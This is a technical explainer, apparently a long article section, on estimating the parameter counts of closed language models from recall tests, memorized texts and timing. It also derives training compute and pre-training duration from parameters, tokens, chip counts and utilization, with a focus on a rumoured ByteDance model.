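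In his reply, Li listed estimates for different penalties, with and without the floor, and with either all open-weight models or only mixture-of-experts models in the calibration. The estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 6.4 to 41 trillion for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. He conceded that he should have published a range, that he had produced the work in about four days with AI agents and no outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

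Li dropped the penalty in the revised paper, so a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero and the floor no longer matters. He also removed 89 questions that an automated check had flagged. The fit across 93 open-weight models has an R² of 0.910. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86 percent were within a factor of three. The 90 percent range is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

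Even this figure is uncertain. Li had already tried scoring without a penalty in his reply to the critics, which gave 7.6 trillion for GPT-5.5. He reports that removing the flagged questions changed individual estimates by less than 5 percent, so most of the drop from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion must have come from other changes between the versions, perhaps in the calibration models or in questions he rewrote.

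The R² of 0.910 also makes the method look more accurate than it is. The 93 models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and almost any test of knowledge will separate models that differ in size by a factor of ten thousand. R² is 0.67 for the 41 mixture-of-experts models alone, which are the relevant comparison for Fable 5 or GPT-5.5.

### How recall estimates go wrong

Models that often decline to answer get low size estimates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the fifth-tier questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent and scored far higher overall. Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters without extended reasoning, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li found that the later releases refuse much more often, which is a likelier explanation for the drop than Anthropic shrinking its best model by more than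 80 percent in two releases. Penalizing wrong answers raises the estimates for models that refuse often and lowers them for models that guess confidently. With a penalty of two points, Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

Training after pre-training can make an estimate too high or too low. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, a further-trained version of a Llama model, is estimated at 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but is estimated at 18 billion. The most worrying case is DeepSeek V4-Pro, because it is the largest model in the calibration. Its score rose by 17 points when it was allowed to reason before answering, and without reasoning its estimated size is about a tenth of the true 1.6 trillion.

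Grok allows a partial check on size estimates for closed models because Musk has given a figure for its size. The revised estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion parameters, about a third below Musk's figure, but their ranges easily include it.

The two methods agree less on the older OpenAI models. Erdil's calculation made GPT-4 nine times as large as GPT-4o. On Li's questions, GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent and GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent, which his line converts to about 620 and 390 billion parameters, a ratio of only 1.6. Both methods have wide enough errors to cover the difference. They could also differ because GPT-4o has a smaller share of its parameters active than GPT-4, which would make it much faster without removing as much stored knowledge.

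Two of Li's findings held up when his critics tested them. One is that among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict recall better than active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This fits the usual rule that stored knowledge depends on the total. The critics noted that the R² values exaggerate the difference, because most of the active counts fall between about 10 and 40 billion, too narrow a range to explain much of the variation in recall. In the first version, the typical error in estimating a model's size was 1.49-fold with total parameters and 1.69-fold with active parameters.

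Recall at a given size has also not clearly improved with time. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain would have been about 1.3 points a month if models had become more efficient at storing facts as quickly as some researchers think they have in general ability. Scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a given size, so a size estimate based on GPQA would make new models look much larger than they are. A recall test calibrated on last year's models should still work on this year's.

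V4.1-Flash may already be an exception if, as DeepSeek reports, it matches V4-Pro's world knowledge at less than half the size. If other developers can do the same with more training data or lookup tables, a line fitted to older models will overestimate the size of newer ones.

### Memorized texts and response times

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, also measures memory, but with texts that nearly every model has seen many times, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Larger models are better at continuing these texts word for word. On 19 models without separate experts, the fit had an R² of 0.95, and every estimate for a model left out of the calibration was within a factor of two of its actual size.

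For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a minimum size. The 16 minimums he calculated were all below the true size, ranging from 11 to 86 percent of it. He calculated a minimum of 405 billion parameters for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, and 111 billion for a Xiaomi model of the same size.

That spread undermines one of the paper's conclusions about closed models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a minimum of 111 billion, and Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models. But if the minimum can be 11 to 86 percent of the true size, a model with a minimum of 111 billion could be anywhere from about 130 billion to 1 trillion. OpenAI could have made its models several times larger between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without changing the minimum.

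Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tried to infer a model's internal dimensions instead. Their method, NightVision, uses response times and the token probabilities that some services return. They tested it on 32 open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters. For models above 3 billion, the average error in the parameter count was about 53 percent when they already knew the width of the model's layers and about 65 percent when they had to estimate it. For smaller models, the error was often over 100 percent.

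NightVision is currently of little use for frontier models. It typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $2 million at Anthropic's price of $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6. Ellis and colleagues also have not tested the timing step on mixture-of-experts models as companies deploy them. The formula that converts width and depth into a parameter count has no term for multiple experts per layer, and Kimi K3 has hundreds. Given Kimi K3's exact width and number of layers, and the formula's default proportions, it would return about 64 billion parameters, or 2 percent of the real total.

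### What each method can bound

The table shows three closed models to which researchers have applied several of these methods. Brackets give the published uncertainty range.

| Model | Price (Premoli and colleagues) | Recall, first version | Recall, revised (Li) | Popular texts (Nikolić) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 trillion (14–150) | 5.3 trillion (1.8–15.6) | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1) | at least 0.43 trillion |
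| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 trillion (5–54) | 1.7 trillion (0.6–5.1) | 0.77 trillion (0.24–2.5) | at least 0.41 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 trillion (3.5–38) | 1.0 trillion (0.35–3.1) | 1.1 trillion (0.33–3.4) | at least 0.11 trillion |

The highest figure for Opus 4.6 is more than a hundred times the lowest. Averaging the figures would not give a meaningful estimate, because they bound different things.

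Recall gives a rough minimum for a model's total size, since a model can store far fewer facts than it has room for and can refuse questions it could answer. The minimum is rough because converting the score to a size can also give too high a figure, as it did for Nemotron. Nikolić's figures are safer as minimums and so less informative.

A model's generation speed gives a maximum for its active parameters, because chips can't generate tokens faster than they can read those parameters. Calculating that maximum requires a reasonable guess about the hardware and precision. Price gives a weaker maximum, since a company might sell below cost for a while, and a high price may reflect a high profit margin rather than a large model. Neither speed nor price limits the total parameter count without an assumption about the share that is active.

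These estimates are more reliable within the range of model sizes used for calibration. The largest model in Li's calibration is V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, and only a handful of others reach 1 trillion. Any larger estimate is an extrapolation that he could not check against a model of known size. This applies to the estimates of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 trillion for Fable 5. The range for Fable 5, 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, includes the industry guess of 5 trillion.

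The line may not stay straight at larger sizes. Among open-weight models, the third, fourth and fifth tiers account for more than 70 percent of its slope. GPT-5.5's overall score of 82.6 percent, with 67 percent on the sixth tier and roughly a quarter on the seventh, implies that it correctly answers about 97 percent of the questions in the first five. A larger model can gain almost nothing on those five, so nearly all further improvement has to come from the two hardest tiers. Among open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size raises scores on these two tiers by only about 8 and 2 points. The gains may be greater at larger sizes, but Li has no open-weight models large enough to test this.

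Kimi K3 offers a chance to test this, since it came out a month after the newest model in Li's data. It replaced V4-Pro as the largest open model, as Willison noted in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026). Li's line predicts a score of 79 percent for its 2.8 trillion parameters. A score of 74 or 84 percent would mean the line was already wrong by a factor of two at that size.

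If Mythos 5 has the reported 8 trillion parameters, it is five times the size of V4-Pro. The line predicts a recall test score of 86.3 percent for a model of that size and 87.8 percent for one with 10 trillion parameters, the maximum reported for ByteDance's model. A slightly more cautious refusal policy could easily hide that 1.5-point difference, so the test can't distinguish between the two sizes.

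None of these methods works yet for the ByteDance model, because they all require querying the model or at least seeing its price, and ByteDance has not released it. Until it does, any estimate of the training compute has to rely on the leaked range of 5 to 10 trillion total parameters and an assumption about what share of them is active.

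## Working out training compute from parameters and data

The compute needed to pre-train a model depends almost entirely on its active parameter count and the number of training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used this rule in their 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and most outside estimates still start from it.

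### Why six operations

For each token, the model performs two operations with a single parameter, *w*, in one of its grids. It multiplies *w* by an input, *x*, and adds the product to a running sum that goes on to the next layer. These operations are part of the forward pass, which is all that a finished model runs when it answers a question.

During training, the program then compares the prediction with the token that came next and works backward through the layers. Suppose *w* is 0.5, *x* is 3, and the program has calculated from the layer above that raising this layer's output by 1 would raise the error by 0.2. It multiplies 0.2 by *x* to get 0.6, the rate at which the error rises with *w*, and adds this to a total for all the tokens in the batch. It also multiplies 0.2 by *w* to get 0.1, the rate at which the error rises with *x*, and adds this to a sum used to calculate the corrections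 for the layer below. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter, and the two from the forward pass bring the total to six.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts that a token skips add no compute in the forward or backward pass. The rule should therefore use the number of active parameters, and using the total is the most common serious mistake in applying it.

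### Five open-weight models

Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot AI pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

where 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. With the total of 1.04 trillion parameters, the answer would be 9.7 × 10²⁵, or 32 times too high. The table gives both results for five models. The token counts come from the developers' technical reports, except for Kimi K3's, which is an assumption.

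| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Wrong result, using total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
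| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5–50 trillion (assumed) | 1.0–3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.6–8.4 × 10²⁶ |

Kimi K2 and the Korean model A.X K2 have nearly the same number of active parameters, but Kimi K2 took almost twice the compute because A.X K2 was trained on fewer tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives the total as 8.2 trillion. V4-Flash has fewer than half as many parameters as A.X K2, both total and active, but took about 50 percent more compute.

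Neither Moonshot AI's launch announcement for Kimi K3 nor Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a detailed summary of the technical report, gives a token count. Moonshot AI's earlier models suggest a range of 15.5 trillion to 50 trillion tokens. The low end is the amount used for Kimi K2, which is unlikely to be all that was used for a model with three times as many active parameters. The high end is based on Kimi K2's ratio of about 480 tokens per active parameter. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5, an intermediate model, by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, for a total of roughly 30 trillion, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). With 30 trillion tokens, Kimi K3 would have taken 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as much as Kimi K2.

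Neurohive explains that Moonshot AI's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency means Kimi K2's methods need about 2.5 times as many operations as Kimi K3's to reach the same prediction error. If that holds at full scale, matching Kimi K3's run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with Kimi K2's methods would take about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or sixteen times the compute of Kimi K2's own run.

The amount of text in a token also varies between tokenizers. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model designed partly for Korean, gives 12.5 trillion training tokens, but says the same data would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares. Motif's tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The developer's own count is the right one for estimating compute, because the model does its arithmetic once per token. Using such counts to compare how much text two models were trained on can give an error of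 a fifth or more.

### Work that the rule does not count

The rule counts only multiplication by parameters. Attention layers also compare each token with the ones before it, which takes some arithmetic that involves no parameters. codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that an ordinary attention layer compares the thousandth token with a thousand earlier positions and the millionth with a million. The total number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the text's length.

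A figure in the Kimi K2 report shows when attention starts to matter. Attention layers run many comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and Kimi K2 has 64 heads per layer. Moonshot AI calculated that doubling the heads would raise the operations needed to run the model by 83 percent at a length of 128,000 tokens. Attention must therefore already account for roughly 83 percent of the operations at that length, about five times as much as the parameters. At 8,000 tokens, it would add only about 15 to 30 percent to the parameters' share.

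Developers do most of their pre-training on short texts, which keeps the error small. According to Neurohive, Moonshot AI started Kimi K3 at 8,000 tokens, moved to 64,000 during pre-training, and went to 256,000 and then a million only in a final stage that used a small part of the budget. Kimi K3 also uses ordinary attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size, so their work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The rule is probably accurate to within a few percent for the early part of the run.

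The active parameter count is a much less reliable guide to the operations needed to run a model on very long inputs. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27 percent as many operations per token as V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. DeepSeek had redesigned the attention layers, which account for most of the operations at that length.

Storing every intermediate result for the backward pass takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Estimators normally leave this repeated work out of training compute and treat it as a loss of speed. The rule also excludes post-training, experiments and abandoned runs, which need separate estimates.

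### How a developer chooses the size

A developer usually starts from a compute budget. Since the rule makes compute proportional to parameters times tokens, the developer can use the same budget to train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into size. With ten times the budget, their results called for a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

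loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last shrinks as the data grows. With a fixed compute budget, doubling *N* means halving *D*, so if a developer keeps enlarging the model, the last term eventually rises by more than the middle one falls. The exponents were similar, which means that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much compute, a developer should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

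Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule, training took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60 percent.

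Chinchilla and Gopher used all their parameters for every token, so it is not obvious how to apply the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 480 tokens per active parameter, which is 24 times the Chinchilla ratio, but only 15 per total parameter, which is slightly below it.

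Developers have therefore fitted new formulas. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI kept the number of selected experts at eight and varied how many the router could choose from. More experts gave a lower loss for the same number of operations. With a ratio of 48 available experts to each selected one, a model needed 1.69 times fewer operations to reach a given loss than with a ratio of 8, 1.39 times fewer than with 16, and 1.15 times fewer than with 32. Each doubling of the ratio saved a little under a fifth of the compute, and the savings had not started to shrink at 48. Moonshot AI stopped at 48 for Kimi K2 because more experts would have complicated the hardware setup, but it used a ratio of 56 for Kimi K3.

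These experiments used around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, thousands of times less than Kimi K2's training run, so the savings could differ at full scale. They help explain why total parameter counts have grown so much faster than active parameter counts. If extra experts improve the model and add almost no arithmetic, a developer short of compute has good reason to add them. ByteDance may be short of compute, which is one reason to expect a low share of active parameters in a 10-trillion-parameter model.

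### Training on more data to make serving cheaper

The Chinchilla ratio gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Serving has therefore used as much compute as training once customers have run three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on. For Kimi K2, that is about 47 trillion tokens.

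Suppose a company expects to serve 100 trillion tokens. A model with 200 billion active parameters would need 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to serve them, and one with 100 billion would need half that. If the company used an extra 10²⁵ FLOP to train the smaller model on more data, until it was as good as the larger one, it would still use 10²⁵ FLOP less overall. Sardana and colleagues added this trade-off to the scaling formula in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, first posted in 2023. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving as training data increased, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though more and more slowly.

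DeepSeek's V4 models fit this logic. V4-Pro had about 670 training tokens per active parameter, and V4-Flash, which DeepSeek sells at a much lower price, had nearly 2,500. With the same training compute, DeepSeek probably could have made a larger, better model than V4-Flash, but customers would have paid more for every answer. Developers call training a smaller model on more data in this way overtraining. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* thinks Kimi K3 is "very likely overtrained" too. This is plausible, but it is a guess without a token count for K3.

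### Memory and communication

Extra experts add little arithmetic, but each one takes up memory. Training needs much more memory than serving because the program stores each parameter at more than one precision, along with its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so 10 trillion parameters need about 160 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 2,000 H100 chips, leaving no room for training text or intermediate results.

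A company that can pre-train a frontier model has far more than 2,000 chips, so memory alone would not stop ByteDance. Moving data between the chips is harder. Developers spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold its selected experts. If too many tokens go to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind and all the others wait. codepointer describes two of Moonshot AI's remedies for Kimi K3. One readjusts the routing after every batch so that all experts get about the same number of tokens. The other sends the selectable experts data at half the usual width, which halves the traffic. A model with several times as many experts would need more of this engineering, and the headline parameter count doesn't show whether ByteDance has managed it.

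Adding experts also means that each one is trained on less text. If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, the average expert, selected for 16 tokens in every 896, was trained on about 540 billion of them. With enough extra experts to bring the total to 10 trillion parameters, the same design would have about 3,270 experts per layer, and the average one would be trained on fewer than 150 billion of the same 30 trillion tokens. To give each expert as much text as in Kimi K3, ByteDance would need about 110 trillion tokens. Experts in a bigger model may need fewer examples, since each can specialize more narrowly, but the arithmetic supports Zhu Wenjia's remark that a very large model makes sense only with far more good data.

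### Where 200 trillion tokens could come from

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted the figure for the poor quality of much web text and for the possibility of training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would be about a ninth of the central estimate.

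Developers run short of high-quality text long before they run out of text altogether. Repeating good pages helps less each time, and a repeated token takes as much compute as a new one. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI therefore had a language model rewrite some of its sources in different styles. In a test, an early version of the model answered 23.8 percent of a set of short factual questions correctly after training on the same encyclopedia text ten times, 27.4 percent after training ten times on a single rewritten version, and 28.9 percent after training once on each of ten different rewritings. The number of passes was the same each time, so the gain came from the variety. Moonshot AI was still cautious about the method and rewrote each of its large collections at most twice.

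In his December talk, Zhu repeated the industry guess that the leading US companies use nearly 200 trillion tokens, perhaps at least half of them synthetic (generated by other models). He said this was several times what Chinese companies use, and that producing 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens might mean generating 1,000 trillion, since the data has to be high quality and dense in reasoning. Wang (2026) published the full text of the talk on December 5 in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*.

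This is a rival's guess, and Zhu was explaining why ByteDance had fallen behind, so a large number suited his argument. Still, parts of it fit other evidence. 200 trillion is four to six times the published counts for recent Chinese models, such as 33 trillion for V4-Pro and 45 trillion for V4.1-Flash. If half of the 200 trillion is synthetic, the other 100 trillion is a third of Epoch AI's central estimate and equal to its low one, so a company could have collected that much, especially if it counts repeated text, licensed material and images. As for the synthetic half, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a fully open project that used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pre-training. (Its largest model has 375 billion parameters and, despite the name, is not a Moonshot AI model.) Ten times as many synthetic tokens seems within reach of a company with OpenAI's budget.

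Generating so much text would itself take a lot of compute, and the rule does not count any of it. With V4-Pro as the generator, 1,000 trillion tokens would cost

2 × 49 billion × 1,000 trillion ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

ten times what DeepSeek spent on pre-training V4-Pro. V4-Flash would do it for 2.6 × 10²⁵, but probably with worse text and more of it to throw away. A company that wants to train on 100 trillion synthetic tokens may have to spend as much on writing them as on learning from them.

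### The range for a 10-trillion-parameter model

The share of parameters active in recent open-weight models gives a range for the active count of ByteDance's model. At 10 trillion total parameters, Kimi K3's share of 3.7 percent would mean 370 billion active parameters, and a share of 1 percent would mean 100 billion. Kimi K3 would have a share of roughly 1 percent if Moonshot AI had raised its total to 10 trillion purely by adding experts, and V4.1-Flash is already close to 1 percent when processing a prompt. Going much lower would be difficult, because about 55 billion of Kimi K3's active parameters, mostly attention and shared parts, are used for every token regardless of the number of experts.

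V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens is a reasonable minimum for the amount of training data, and Zhu's 200 trillion is a high maximum. The table shows the training compute in FLOP.

| Active share of 10 trillion | 33 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100 billion) | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2% (200 billion) | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
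| 3.7% (370 billion) | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |

The values range from about twice V4-Pro's compute to 46 times as much, so the highest is 22 times the lowest. The lowest roughly equals the middle estimate for Kimi K3, which has little more than a quarter as many parameters. If the finished model has 5 trillion parameters, every value halves, and the lowest is then about equal to V4-Pro's compute.

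The number of tokens matters most, because it changes the result by a factor of six. The share of parameters that are active changes it by a factor of 3.7, and the choice between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, the only one of these numbers reported in headlines, changes it by a factor of two. But developers take the number of active parameters into account when choosing the number of tokens. If ByteDance kept to Kimi K2's ratio of 480 tokens per active parameter, it would use 48 trillion tokens with 100 billion active parameters and about 180 trillion with 370 billion. Compute would then grow with the square of the number of active parameters, from 2.9 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

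The active share could also be higher than in the table, which relies on open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. The forum participant who thought Kimi K3 overtrained puts the "sparsity" of Mythos 5 at "maybe 8x". If that means total parameters divided by active ones, Mythos 5 has an active share of about 12 percent. Training a 10-trillion-parameter model with that share on only 33 trillion tokens would take 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 8x figure is one person's guess. But a company with limited access to the best chips has more reason than Anthropic to keep the share low, and no public evidence rules out a 12 percent share for either company.

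The right-hand column is the least likely for ByteDance, because Zhu said that Chinese companies use several times less data than the 200 trillion tokens he attributed to their US rivals. With about 2 percent of parameters active and 33 to 100 trillion tokens, the run would take between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or four to twelve times as much as V4-Pro.

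## Working out how long pre-training takes

The length of a run depends on how much compute it needs and how fast the chips deliver it:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization).

A chip's peak speed is the figure on its data sheet, and utilization is the share of that speed that a run turns into useful work. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 35 percent utilization, 10,000 H800s perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second. They would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what V4-Pro took, in 33 days.

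### Why chips run below their peak speed

A chip reaches its peak speed only while it multiplies large grids of numbers without a pause. During training it also has to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with thousands of other chips, and it sits idle whenever the others are late. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), ByteDance's account of its training system, reports that a few machines took about 10 percent longer than the rest to do the same calculations. Those machines slowed the whole cluster because all the chips combine their corrections after each batch.

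Each chip spends a larger share of its time waiting when a run uses more chips. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 175 billion parameters on different numbers of Nvidia's Ampere chips, the generation before the H100, and kept the batch the same size. Utilization fell from 59.1 percent with 3,072 chips to 55.2 percent with 12,288, because each chip had less arithmetic to do between exchanges. The time needed for 300 billion tokens fell from 6.53 days to 1.75, so four times the chips made the run 3.7 times as fast. The choice of software affected utilization more than the number of chips did, since the open-source program Megatron-LM reached only 41.2 percent on the same 12,288 chips.

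Those results are for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because the chips also have to send tokens back and forth between experts. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes a later version of ByteDance's system, which trained a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM. Using 1,440 chips of the H100's generation, it processed 1.41 million tokens per second. At that pace, training on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take nine months, so developers use far more chips.

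Outside estimators usually assume much less than 55 percent for Chinese developers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) put pre-training on H800s at 15 to 35 percent. These are their 10th and 90th percentiles, so a run could fall outside the range. The range is lower than Epoch AI's usual assumption because the H800 has the H100's peak speed but moves data more slowly. They put reinforcement learning lower still, at 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, because the chips spend much of that stage generating answers.

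The two figures conflict less than they seem to. ByteDance's 55 percent dates from 2023 and applies to an older chip and an easier kind of model. A chip with a lower peak speed can also be slower despite higher utilization. Jiang and colleagues report a total speed that works out at about 176 trillion operations per second for each Ampere chip, and an H800 at 35 percent does nearly twice that. In his December talk, Zhu Wenjia repeated the figure of more than 55 percent and said that later systems had made mixture-of-experts training much more efficient, according to Wang, but he gave no utilization for them. Applying 55 percent to a mixture-of-experts model on H800s therefore assumes a result that ByteDance has not published.

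Developers also count operations differently. Some count only the six operations per parameter, while the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also includes the comparisons in the attention layers. Including these would add about 3 percent to the count for ByteDance's 175-billion-parameter model, with its texts of 2,048 tokens, and much more for long texts. Developers also tend to measure utilization while the run is going well. If a cluster is down for a tenth of the time, a measured utilization of 40 percent averages 36 percent over the whole run.

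Utilization also changes during a run. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that the company's engineers start with a simple version of the training code and keep improving it. Over one long mixture-of-experts job, utilization rose to 1.58 times its initial level. An end date projected from the first week would have been much too late.

### Checking the formula on DeepSeek V3

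DeepSeek published nearly everything needed to check the formula in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule from the previous section gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, that is about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, which is consistent with the company's statement that it took "less than two months". Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion useful operations per second, or 35 percent of its peak.

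This calculation shows that the published numbers are consistent with each other, but it doesn't predict the duration, because the 35 percent comes from the known duration. An outsider who knew the chip count and used Denain and Wu's range would have predicted between 54 and 125 days. The actual duration is at the short end of that range.

DeepSeek's use of low precision partly explains why. The peak of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers (BF16), but DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits, which the chip handles faster. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 trillion for 8-bit runs. Measured against that peak, V3's utilization was 23 percent rather than 35 percent, although the chips did the same work in the same time. An estimate of training time therefore has to use the same peak that the utilization was calculated from. Combining 35 percent with the 8-bit peak would give 35 days for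 a run that took 54.

### Testing "three to six months"

The Financial Times's source said that pre-training typically takes three to six months. Running the formula backwards shows how much compute that would buy. It needs a number of chips, and ByteDance has not said how many it is using, so the 50,000 H800-class chips here are purely an assumption. At 35 percent utilization, 90 days give

50,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 90 days ≈ 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

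and 180 days give 2.7 × 10²⁶.

Both results are above the 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that seemed most likely for a 10-trillion-parameter model. With this cluster, ByteDance would finish such a run in 27 to 80 days, which is shorter than the source's "three to six months". Either the run needs more compute, or ByteDance is using fewer chips or getting less compute from each one, or the source's figure doesn't apply to this model.

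The table shows how many days a run of 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take with other assumptions.

| H800-class chips | 15% utilization | 25% utilization | 35% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 156–468 days | 94–281 days | 67–201 days |
| 50,000 | 62–187 days | 37–112 days | 27–80 days |
| 100,000 | 31–94 days | 19–56 days | 13–40 days |

Six of the nine combinations allow a run of three to six months. A 90-day run on 20,000 chips at 15 percent utilization would use 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 180-day run on 100,000 chips at 35 percent would use 5.4 × 10²⁶. That range covers almost every value in the previous section's table, so the reported duration rules out very little. The reported run is feasible, though, since ByteDance could train a model of this size in a normal length of time with 20,000 to 50,000 chips.

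The company has also run a large job for that long before. Wan and colleagues describe a three-month training job on 9,600 chips. They don't name the chip, but if it was comparable to the H800 and ran at 35 percent utilization, the job used about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two-thirds of the low end of the range for the new model.

These estimates would change if ByteDance trains on Chinese chips, which have different peak speeds. No published source shows what utilization ByteDance gets from them on a very large model. Zhu said in December that the company had pre-trained its open-weight Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips and that the experience would help it do larger runs on the next generation.

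### Why runs longer than about nine months stop paying

A developer short of chips could train for longer, and training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release, and found that their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

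This can't go on indefinitely, because a long run ties the developer to old chips and old methods. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* treats the problem as a choice of starting date. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date, *T*, and starts at *S*. The run lasts *T* − *S*. A later start leaves less time, but each dollar buys more compute because chips have improved. If efficiency grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the developer wants the largest value of

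(*T* − *S*) × e^(*gS*).

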